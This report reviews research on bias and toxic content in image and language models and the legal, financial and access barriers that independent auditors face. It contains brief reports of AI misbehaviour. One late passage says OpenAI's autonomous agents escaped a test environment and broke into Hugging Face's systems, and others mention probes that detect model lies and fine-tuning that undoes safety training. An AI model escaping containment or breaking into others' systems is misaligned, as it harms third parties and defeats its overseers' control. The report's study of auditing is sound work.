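They also had two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion draw each category about 100 times, and counted the women.

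Categories that appeared more often with women in the dataset were usually associated more with women in the models too. A linear fit had an R² of 0.57 to 0.71 for CLIP, depending on the test photographs, and about 0.64 for Stable Diffusion. The CLIP figures come from the larger of two word lists. The fit was weaker for the smaller list, which has more adjectives that also describe things other than people.

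R² is the share of the variation between categories that the line accounts for. It does not mean that the data caused 60 to 70 percent of the models' bias and something else caused the rest, and it does not measure how large the bias is. Suppose women appear in 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of a dataset's pictures of four occupations, and a generator draws women 5, 35, 65 and 95 percent of the time. These points lie on a straight line, so R² is 1, even though the generator exaggerates every imbalance.

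A correlation also cannot rule out a common cause. The same stereotypes appear across the web, so a model trained on a different crawl might match LAION-400M's statistics almost as well. Stable Diffusion is a partial example, because its developers trained it on parts of the larger LAION-5B.

The result for race was inconclusive because too few captions paired the categories with people who were not white. The study therefore does not show whether LAION-400M's association between Middle Eastern people and crime words carries over to models.

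### Faces matched to the word "criminal"

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested directly for racial bias in 14 models from OpenCLIP, a project that publishes open versions of CLIP. Some of the models were trained on LAION-400M and others on LAION-2B-en. Only three model designs had versions trained on both datasets, so the comparison between datasets depends on those three.

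The test used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset. The people photographed consented, received payment and stated their own race and gender. They all wore the same grey T-shirt and had neutral expressions. For each face, a model picked the best match from eight descriptions: a human being, an animal, a gorilla, a chimpanzee, an orangutan, a thief, a criminal or a suspicious person. The table shows how often it picked "criminal", first when trained on LAION-400M and then when trained on LAION-2B-en.

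| Group | ViT-B-16 (smaller) | ViT-B-32 (smaller) | ViT-L-14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black women | 44% → 33% | 81% → 8% | 21% → 41% |
| Latina women | 21% → 14% | 16% → 1% | 4% → 39% |
| White women | 13% → 21% | 9% → 1% | 2% → 23% |
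| Asian women | 7% → 2% | 11% → 0% | 0% → 7% |

With the bigger dataset, the larger model picked "criminal" much more often for every group. The two smaller models picked it less often, except that ViT-B-16 picked it more often for white women. All six versions picked it more often for Black men than for other men. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 65 and 69 percent for Black and Latino men in the larger model, but these are percentage points.)

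For Black men, the larger model mostly replaced one insulting label with another. Its "criminal" matches rose while its "suspicious person" matches fell by about 65 points, and its "human being" matches hardly changed. White women's "human being" matches fell by 56 points.

The test also forces a choice among eight descriptions, seven of which are offensive when applied to a person. Birhane and colleagues accept that other labels, wording or model designs could easily reverse the results, and that they could not control details such as the length of training. But they say they copied OpenAI's bias test and OpenCLIP's example code, made no unusual choices, and still found serious bias.

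The two datasets differ in content as well as size, so comparing them cannot show which difference caused the changes. The same problem affects the count of hateful captions.

### Separating size from source

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, tried to separate the two by adding OpenAI's original CLIP models, which learned from a private dataset of 400 million pairs. Comparing these with models trained on LAION-400M changes the source of the data but not the amount. They used two sets of photographs, FairFace and PATA, and measured how unevenly each model matched people to crime-related words:

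- skew = (higher group's rate − lower group's rate) ÷ lower group's rate

If a model matches 12 percent of one group and 8 percent of another to crime words, the skew is 0.5. For race, the skew is an average over all pairs of groups.

| Model size and training data | Gender skew, FairFace | Gender skew, PATA | Race skew, FairFace | Race skew, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, OpenAI 400M | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
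| Smaller, LAION-400M | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| Smaller, LAION-2B | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| Larger, OpenAI 400M | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| Larger, LAION-400M | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| Larger, LAION-2B | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

Switching from OpenAI's data to LAION-400M changed the skew by an average of 1.6, up or down, while moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B changed it by 1.0. This gives some support to the claim in the paper's title, but the direction of the effect is much less clear. According to the abstract, LAION's data improved gender fairness and increased racial skew. In this table, however, it worsened gender fairness in three of four comparisons and reduced racial skew in three of four. More LAION data increased the skew in six of eight comparisons.

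Such swings are not surprising, because the models matched only 3 to 13 percent of the portraits to crime words, and a ratio between two small rates is unstable. The larger LAION-2B model matched 3 percent of FairFace portraits to crime words, but a model with the same design and training data matched up to 77 percent of a group to "criminal" in the Chicago test. The choice of labels and photographs can evidently matter as much as the training data.

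A cleaner way to study the effect of dataset size is to take different amounts of data from the same kind of source. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion examples from the web. The extra data did not reduce their tendency to match random images to "male" rather than "female", or their associations between gender and occupation. Models may even learn subtler prejudices from more data. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examines 43 CLIP models, and only those trained on the largest dataset reproduced the way people judge trustworthiness and sexuality from faces.

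### Two surveys that seem to disagree

Larger surveys of models also link bias to training data, but their findings differ on whether careful filtering helps. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets, measuring how strongly each model associated groups of people with pleasant or unpleasant things. The choice of dataset predicted the strength of these associations, while the amount of data, the number of parameters and the model's design did not. Datasets filtered to improve model accuracy were associated with more bias, and the DFN family of datasets was associated with the most.

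Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, measured the accuracy of 194 models for the group on which each was least accurate. In one test, the models had to recognise blond hair in CelebA's celebrity photographs, where blond men are rare. Models trained on DFN-5B did best, with an average worst-group accuracy of 86 percent.

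The two surveys measured different things, so both can be right. A model may recognise a blond man's hair correctly and still associate men with unpleasant words. Ghate and colleagues also combined their tests of social groups with tests of whether a model finds flowers more pleasant than insects. A higher score can therefore partly reflect how well a model has learned ordinary associations, and accurate models did tend to score higher on the flower and insect tests. The evidence that accuracy filters increase prejudice is weaker than the evidence that the choice of dataset matters.

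### Training with and without toxic text

Language models provide the most direct evidence. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each. For some, they kept the model design the same but first used the Perspective API to remove training documents above a chosen toxicity score.

Models trained on more heavily filtered data produced less toxic text, so toxic data does cause toxic output. But these models were worse at recognising toxicity, even after further training on labelled examples. The strictest filter removed 39 percent of the data and lowered question-answering scores by 2.7 percent on average. Some of that loss may come from having less data. But removing the 8 percent of the data with the lowest toxicity scores raised question-answering scores by 1.7 percent, which a smaller dataset cannot explain.

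The experiment used Perspective both to select text for removal and to score the models' output, so it could miss any abuse that Perspective fails to detect. Other features of the text also affected how toxic the output was. Filters that removed poorly written text made the output more toxic, although text rated low in quality was about as profane as text rated high. Books scored high for both quality and toxicity. Removing them from another dataset, where they made up 7 percent of the text, reduced toxic output by about 6 percent.

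A newer experiment, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, connects toxic text to stereotypes. Researchers at Cambridge deleted the toxic and hateful sentences from the BabyLM corpus and trained a small model on the rest. This significantly reduced bias, measured by how often the model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt the model's language ability just as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic content itself was responsible. Having another language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely helped surprisingly little, possibly because that model added biases of its own.

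The same researchers also added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that mentioned gender. This reduced bias more than duplicating random sentences did. Their models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers recommend confirming such results on larger ones.

### Whether some toxic text is useful

After this first stage of training, developers usually train a model further to behave well before releasing it. A model whose earlier training included some abusive text may respond better to this further training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They tried several ways to make each model less toxic, and scored the toxicity of its answers to two sets of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

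| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
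| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. The biggest gains on ToxiGen came from steering, which finds a pattern in the model's internal numbers that distinguishes toxic from harmless text and shifts the numbers away from it as the model writes. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on little abusive text does not represent abuse separately from other ideas, so suppressing it damages those ideas too. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal numbers of a model trained with 4chan text.

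With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10 percent of the training data was 4chan text, and it rose at higher proportions. Strong steering also damaged general language ability more in the model trained on 4chan. The best proportion could be very different for a much larger model. The study also did not test whether the extra 4chan text increased stereotypes, as the BabyLM result suggests it might.

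Filtering a subject out of training data may work better for a body of knowledge, such as medicine, than for toxicity. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explains that a model trained without medical text can learn to refuse medical questions by distinguishing unfamiliar words from familiar ones, but abusive sentences often use ordinary words. Developers may also have less need to filter data to improve performance. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), large models with enough training can benefit even from text that developers consider poor, though this result concerns the models' abilities, not their toxicity or bias.

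### What later training leaves behind

Further training can change a model's output without removing what it has learned. The 2020 study *RealToxicityPrompts* found that additional training made models produce less toxic text when generating freely, but that some prompts could still elicit it. Li and colleagues cite later evidence that such training bypasses the mechanism that produces toxic text but does not remove it. Later fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back, even unintentionally, so anyone who can modify a model may undo its developer's corrections.

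Reducing one bias can also increase another. Al Sahili and colleagues tested a method that removes signs of gender and race from CLIP's representation of text. On FairFace, it reduced the smaller OpenAI model's gender skew for crime words from 1.19 to 0.11, but raised its race skew from 1.81 to 2.95. The share of all portraits matched to crime words also rose, from 8 to 28 percent, and an auditor who checked only gender skew would have missed both increases.

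## Why independent audits are difficult

Most external auditors have neither a published dataset nor a cooperative company. Thiel could search LAION-5B for abuse images because LAION had published the dataset, and Bommasani and colleagues could study hiring decisions because pymetrics shared its records. Without such access, auditors have to infer how a system behaves from the outside, often with little money, and some have faced legal threats for trying.

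### Undisclosed training data

OpenAI's 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3 listed the main training sources, including Common Crawl, two collections of books and Wikipedia, and gave the size of each. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of how it had built the training dataset, citing competition and safety. Most leading developers now keep their training data secret too.

Auditors can study open datasets as stand-ins for private ones. They can count hateful captions in LAION-400M, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for the private dataset used to train the original CLIP. Many developers use Common Crawl, but they filter it differently, and the audits of C4 and FineWeb found that filtered datasets can contain quite different kinds of toxic text. Developers may also train on licensed material and their customers' conversations, which open datasets mostly lack.

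Secrecy also protects a developer from criticism. LAION took its dataset down after Thiel's audit, and MIT withdrew Tiny Images after Prabhu and Birhane's audit. A company that does not release its data avoids this risk, even if the data contains similar material.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty covers models released since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. In the official template, developers name the main public datasets they used and the web domains that supplied the most content. Large companies must list the top 10 percent of domains. Developers report the amount of text only in three broad bands, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

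Such a summary can help an auditor choose a better stand-in dataset by showing whether a model learned from Common Crawl or a particular forum. But it contains no examples to read or count. Two developers could list the same domains but have very different amounts of hate speech in their data if one filtered the pages more carefully.

### Privacy, trade secrets and misuse

Companies have some good reasons to refuse access. In the 2010s a Cambridge University researcher used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over its handling of users' data.

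Access can also expose trade secrets or help people misuse a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that people have used even black-box access to extract training data, build rival models from a system's answers and get around its safeguards. Someone who can see a model's internals could do more damage.

Privacy is a weaker reason to limit researchers' access to data when a company sells the same data. X, formerly Twitter, cited confidentiality to limit researchers' access while selling equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026).

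Researchers can also work with sensitive data under supervision. As Lancieri, Peukert and Tucker (2026) describe in *6 principles for independent research in a digital world*, people who want to study confidential US census records may need a background check, training and project approval, and may have to work in a secure room. Officials also check that the results do not reveal personal information. Privacy concerns therefore justify controls on how auditors handle data, but are a poor reason to refuse every request.

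### Secret software in court

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose evidence, but judges often accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines disputes over TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly DNA evidence points to a suspect. Courts declined to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where the parties contested access.

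In one of these cases, a California court reasoned in 2015 that the defendant could rely on published descriptions and validation studies. But in 2021 a New Jersey court ordered disclosure. It pointed out that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered as evidence.

The New Jersey defendant also had an unusually helpful precedent in FST, another DNA program that used the same general method. Experts had examined FST's code and found that it left out some weakly informative genetic data. This undocumented omission could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. The experts saw the code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release.

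Most defendants have no such example. They face what Cen and colleagues call a "Catch-22", because a court may refuse to let them see the code until they show that it matters, which they cannot do without seeing it.

COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, raised a similar dispute. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing although the defendant could not examine how the software had calculated it. The court did require future reports to warn judges that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. ProPublica audited COMPAS without the code by comparing many defendants' scores with their arrest records, but a defendant who has only his own score cannot make that comparison.

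### Terms of service and computer crime law

Scraping audits need automated data collection and sock puppet audits need fake accounts, but many websites' terms of service forbid both. In the United States, auditors long feared that breaking these terms might also be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it illegal to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access.

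Christian Sandvig, Christo Wilson and two other academics wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake applicants and employers. This would break the sites' terms of service, and they feared being prosecuted for it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. With the ACLU's help, they sued the US government in 2016, arguing that the threat of prosecution violated their right to free speech. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court concluded that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. It then dismissed the case because the academics no longer had a prosecution to fear.

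A district court's ruling does not bind other courts. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer did not violate it by searching a database he was entitled to use, even though his purpose was improper. But the court left open whether a contract alone can limit someone's authorised access.

Auditors in the United States now face much less criminal risk, but a company can still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

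### Data donation and the Ad Observatory

In data donation, users give researchers either a copy of what a platform shows them, as in a crowd-sourced audit, or the platform's records about them, which they download themselves. The auditor does not have to impersonate anyone, and the donors have consented.

Researchers at New York University used this method for the Ad Observatory, launched in 2020. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. Facebook's public ad library did not include these explanations, which could help an auditor find out whether advertisers were targeting or excluding particular groups.

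In October 2020, Facebook told NYU to stop collecting data through its browser extension. In August 2021, it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to the ad library. Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to share it, and linked its decision to a privacy order from the FTC. An FTC official replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

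The researchers responded that the people who had not consented were advertisers, whose ads were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends. Facebook's concern was legitimate in principle, as the Cambridge Analytica scandal had shown, but the evidence that this extension violated anyone's privacy was weak.

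Data donation also has statistical problems. People who volunteer may differ from other users in age, politics or interest in technology, and the ads they see may differ too. An auditor can adjust for differences that donors report, but not for unmeasured ones.

### X's lawsuit against a critic

In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published reports accusing X of failing to act on hateful posts. X sued, claiming that CCDH had scraped the site in breach of its terms and improperly obtained data through another company's account. X sought tens of millions of dollars in damages for lost advertising. It did not sue for defamation, so it did not have to prove that the reports were false.

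A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024. The judge concluded that X was trying to punish CCDH for its criticism and perhaps deter others (Samuel, 2025, *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*). X appealed.

Even a failed lawsuit can be expensive to defend against. Samuel cites a 2023 study by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which found that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of X. Fear of a lawsuit was common. But X also ended free access to its data that year, so the lawsuit cannot explain all of these changes.

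### Proposals for legal protection

Lancieri and colleagues want laws that explicitly protect researchers who collect public data in good faith. They also recommend laws that let courts quickly dismiss weak lawsuits intended to silence critics. Most US states have such laws, but these vary in strength and in how well they cover academics. (Lancieri and colleagues write that the EU has no direct equivalent, but it adopted a directive on these lawsuits in 2024. The directive applies to civil cases with a cross-border element.)

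The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that US senators reintroduced in January 2026, would give researchers access to platforms' internal data. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, would approve their projects.

AI companies could also offer protection voluntarily. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks them to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. This would help auditors run paired tests of chatbots, for example, which may require sending many offensive prompts. The promise would need to define good faith clearly, because someone looking for ways to abuse a model may send the same prompts.

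### Closed and expensive platform data

Researchers used to get much of their social media data from free interfaces. They used data from Twitter's interface in more than 17,500 academic papers between 2020 and 2023, according to Samuel. Twitter, now X, withdrew free academic access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Access to X can now cost more than $42,000 a month.

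The HateDay study, which tested hate speech classifiers on random tweets, used posts from September 2022. To repeat it on today's X, researchers would need a large budget or permission from the company. They could not reuse the old tweets, because the platform's users and moderation have changed.

Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which has stricter conditions and does not track posts in real time.

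### Researchers' rights in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to some of this data from platforms and search engines that at least 10 percent of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of covered services (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), which brought the total to 28 (Law360, *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*).

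The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, so audits of hate speech and discrimination can qualify. A company that sells hiring software would not normally fall under these rules, however serious the software's effects.

Article 40 of the act provides two kinds of access:

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
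|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers at universities and some non-profits | Researchers at research organisations |
| Where they apply | The platform | A national regulator |
| Examples | Posts, comments and view counts | Records of how a platform profiles users or flags content |
| Position in autumn 2026 | Available, but often incomplete | No known approvals |

Applying for non-public data is demanding. European Commission (2025) guidance requires researchers to publish their results free of charge, meet data security standards, show that they have no commercial interests and file a separate application for each platform. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters makes the final decision. For most large platforms, that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells researchers to consider first whether public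 data would be enough.

This route opened in October 2025 (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had not yet approved any (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). Regulators often question applicants over several rounds. Some delay is normal in a new system, but an auditor who wants to study an election or a newly released product cannot wait a year for data.

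Applicants also must request records they have never seen. The act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described the catalogues so far as superficial.

ChatGPT's inclusion under the DSA could help auditors of language models. The DSA has no category for AI systems, so the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. The resulting duties begin four months after the designation, around the end of 2026. Most of ChatGPT's answers appear in private conversations, so the right to public data may not help auditors much. They will probably need non-public data, such as records of how often the system refuses requests from different kinds of users.

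### The fine against X

The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. Its first such decision, in December 2025, fined X €120 million, of which €40 million was for obstructing researchers. According to Bekavac and Palmieri, X interpreted eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could get and for how long, and banned them from collecting public data themselves. This last ban was in X's terms of service, which prohibited scraping, as Pingen notes in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*.

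In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these problems. X promised free access to public data, faster decisions and new terms that do not forbid eligible researchers from scraping. X has six months to make the changes, and an outside auditor will then check them. A board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, partly because of its audit measures, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission approved it after clarifying several points.

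X is trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced that it will join the case, as reported in Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

X's promise on scraping is also limited. X could stop forbidding it in the contract and still use technical measures to block it.

### What official interfaces leave out

Even researchers with approved access may receive incomplete data. Bekavac and Palmieri tested this during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. They recorded every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed showed to their sock puppet accounts, then requested the same posts through the platforms' research interfaces.

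Instagram's interface excludes accounts with few followers, and that rule alone left out 49.35 percent of the posts the sock puppet accounts had seen. On TikTok, 17.7 to 23.3 percent of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts. Some had already received millions of views.

Such losses can distort an estimate of toxic content. Suppose users see 10,000 posts, of which 200 are hateful. If the platform later removes half of the hateful posts and a tenth of the others, 100 hateful and 8,820 other posts remain. An auditor who then uses the interface will find that 1.1 percent of posts are hateful, although the rate among the posts users saw was 2 percent. The platform may deserve credit for removing the posts, but the auditor cannot tell how many people saw them first.

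The interfaces also leave out information about each post. TikTok sends 186 data fields to a user's browser but only 32 to researchers. Many of the missing fields show how the platform treated the post, such as whether it added a warning or reduced the post's visibility. Without them, an auditor cannot easily check whether a platform suppresses posts by one group more than another.

Meta also limits researchers to 1,000 queries a week. Bekavac and Palmieri estimate that downloading the comments on a few viral posts could use up the whole allowance.

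Researchers could measure the gaps in the official data only because they had collected the posts independently. If a platform blocks scraping and sock puppets, nobody outside the company can tell whether its official data is complete.

### Money, safety and political pressure

In 2025 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 91 researchers on six continents. Nearly nine in ten called funding their biggest challenge, about seven in ten reported concerns about their safety, and about six in ten struggled to get basic data. The sample is small, the coalition campaigns on these issues, and people with problems may have been more likely to answer. The survey covers technology research in general, so it does not show how many audits of bias or toxic content failed for lack of money.

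The dangers vary by country. Researchers in Venezuela reported that police confiscated their equipment when they walked near peaceful protests, and Palestinian researchers described surveillance with spyware.

In the United States, federal funding has become less reliable. In April 2025 the NSF announced that it would not support research meant to combat misinformation if others could use it to restrict Americans' free speech. By May the government had ended more than 1,600 NSF grants worth over $1 billion, according to Samuel. Only some of these grants concerned technology companies. Some private foundations have also withdrawn from research on platforms because they consider it too controversial.

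The Stanford Internet Observatory, where Thiel worked, faced congressional subpoenas and lawsuits from conservative groups over its work on elections. Its founding director left and Stanford cut most of its staff in 2024. Samuel attributes the closure to political pressure. Stanford denied that outside pressure was the cause and said the centre's original grants were running out. Both may have contributed, since legal costs and controversy make it harder to find new funding.

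In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. They included Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, and two leaders of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Ahmed, a permanent US resident, sued, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him.

The State Department presented the bans as a defence of free speech. Some of the five had campaigned for stricter moderation, which is different from measuring what a platform does. But CCDH does both, and foreign researchers who publish similar findings may now wonder whether they could lose their visas.

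### How much access an auditor needs

Auditors usually ask for more access than companies want to give. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors often need to see inside a model. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can test only a tiny share of the possible inputs and may miss a rare failure. An auditor with access to the internals can use software to calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause harmful output. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether suppressed behaviour returns, and look for the cause of a problem. Casper and colleagues add that documents, code and training data can help auditors decide what to test.

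Goyal and colleagues tested the value of access experimentally. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. Each had a known fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups, much like a difference in selection rates. A neural network called a probe served as the auditor and estimated the gap from a classifier's outputs on between 4 and 100 queries.

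The researchers varied the number of queries, how much of the classifier the probe could access, and the size of the probe, which represented the auditor's computing resources. They also simulated two other audits. In one, the probe had to detect when a developer had returned the classifier's answer to a different input. In the other, it had to detect lies by four large language models.

| Task | More queries or examples | Larger probe | More access to internals |
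|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap (reduction in average error) | 4–10 points with larger probes | 2–10 points | 1–3 points |
| Detect doctored answers (gain in score) | Helped up to about 100 queries | Little gain beyond the smallest probes | About 19 points in total |
| Detect lies (gain in score) | 17 points without internals, 6 with them | At most 3.5 points with 3,000 examples | 13 points for the first layer, 1 or less for each further layer |

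The detection score is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

More queries help with the fairness gap because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, which the auditor can already see. The usual formula for the effect of chance on a difference between two selection rates shows how much the number of queries matters:

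- typical chance error = √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of queries for each group. If a system selects about half of each group, the typical error in the estimated difference between the rates is 10 percentage points with 50 queries per group and 1 point with 5,000. Inspecting the model's internals does little to reduce the need for these queries.

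The probe did no better than guessing at detecting doctored answers when it was given only the classifier's final yes or no, however many queries it had. A false "yes" looks exactly like a true one, but an auditor with access to the classifier's internals can tell that it came from a different input.

In the lie detection test, more data could not fully replace access to the model's internals. Probes scored 90 percent with 3,000 examples and no internal access, and 92 percent with only 100 examples and access to one internal layer. With 3,000 examples and one layer, they scored 98 percent. But with the most data and full access, the average score fell from 99 to 67 percent on kinds of lies absent from the training data, and extra access sometimes lowered the score on such lies.

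These results are compatible with most of Casper and colleagues' argument. To measure how often a hiring tool selects men and women, an auditor mainly needs many realistic queries. *Gender Shades* and the paired tests of résumés found large differences without any access to internals. Auditors have a much stronger reason to examine a model's internals when they want to know whether it has unlearned abusive language or only learned to avoid it in ordinary use.

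The experiment also has limits. The classifiers used only five input features, while a language model may respond to anything in a long document. Goyal and colleagues trained the probe for fairness gaps on 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps they knew. A real auditor has no such collection. They also did not test access to documents or training data. In the health-care audit, the most useful information was that the algorithm predicted cost, which an auditor could learn from a description of the system without seeing its internals.

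Auditors and companies can sometimes negotiate. A company that will not reveal its model's internals could offer free queries, computing power or a version that stays unchanged during the audit. For an audit of selection rates, such help may be more useful than the internals. But many researchers do not get even these resources. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 publications about auditing whole AI systems, including how their parts work together. Nearly two-thirds proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one. The review found that access to information and resources strongly influenced how people designed audits.

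### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for money or access has a reason to avoid offending it. The DSA requires independent audits of large platforms, but each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. According to Bekavac and Palmieri, these auditors have mostly checked whether procedures exist. X received the only critical report in the first round and then switched to another firm. X may have had other reasons for switching, but other auditors could reasonably conclude that they may lose a client if they criticize it.

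A company can also limit an investigation by restricting access. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A bias audit on the same terms could miss any problem outside the agreed questions. A company that knows when it is under audit may also give the auditor better answers than it gives the public.

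A good contract can reduce some of these risks by securing the auditor's payment and right to publish in advance, as pymetrics' agreements with its university auditors largely did. It can also list exactly what the company may remove, such as source code or personal data.

A contract cannot stop a company from choosing an undemanding auditor, and even an honest audit can be misleading if its scope is narrow. The auditor may also still hope for future work from the company. Researchers employed by the company depend on it even more, as Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru over a research paper illustrates.

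Lancieri and colleagues recommend that academic journals require authors to publish their data agreements with companies. Readers could then see whether a company had the right to review the findings or exclude certain questions. Researchers would also have more bargaining power, because the company would know its terms would become public. This requirement would not help with audits by commercial firms, which rarely appear in journals.

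Another option is for a regulator to choose the auditor and charge the company. The EU already collects an annual fee from large platforms to pay for supervision, so it has a way to raise the money. The auditor would then depend on the regulator rather than the company, which could be a problem if a government wanted to protect or punish the company.

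## The work of scholars of colour

Scholars of colour carried out many of the audits that others in this field have copied. Several of them, including Safiya Noble, Timnit Gebru and Abeba Birhane, describe themselves as Black women.

| Year | Scholars | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Latanya Sweeney | Tested whether ads hinting at an arrest appeared more often with Black-associated names |
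| 2018 | Safiya Noble | Studied how search engines portray Black women, in *Algorithms of Oppression* |
| 2018 | Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru | Compared face analysis products by skin type and gender, in *Gender Shades* |
| 2018 | Gebru and colleagues | Proposed "datasheets", which record how and why a dataset was made and what it should not be used for |
| 2020 | Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues | Wrote a step-by-step procedure for companies that audit their own systems before release |
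| 2020 | Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane | Read the labels and pictures in Tiny Images and ImageNet |

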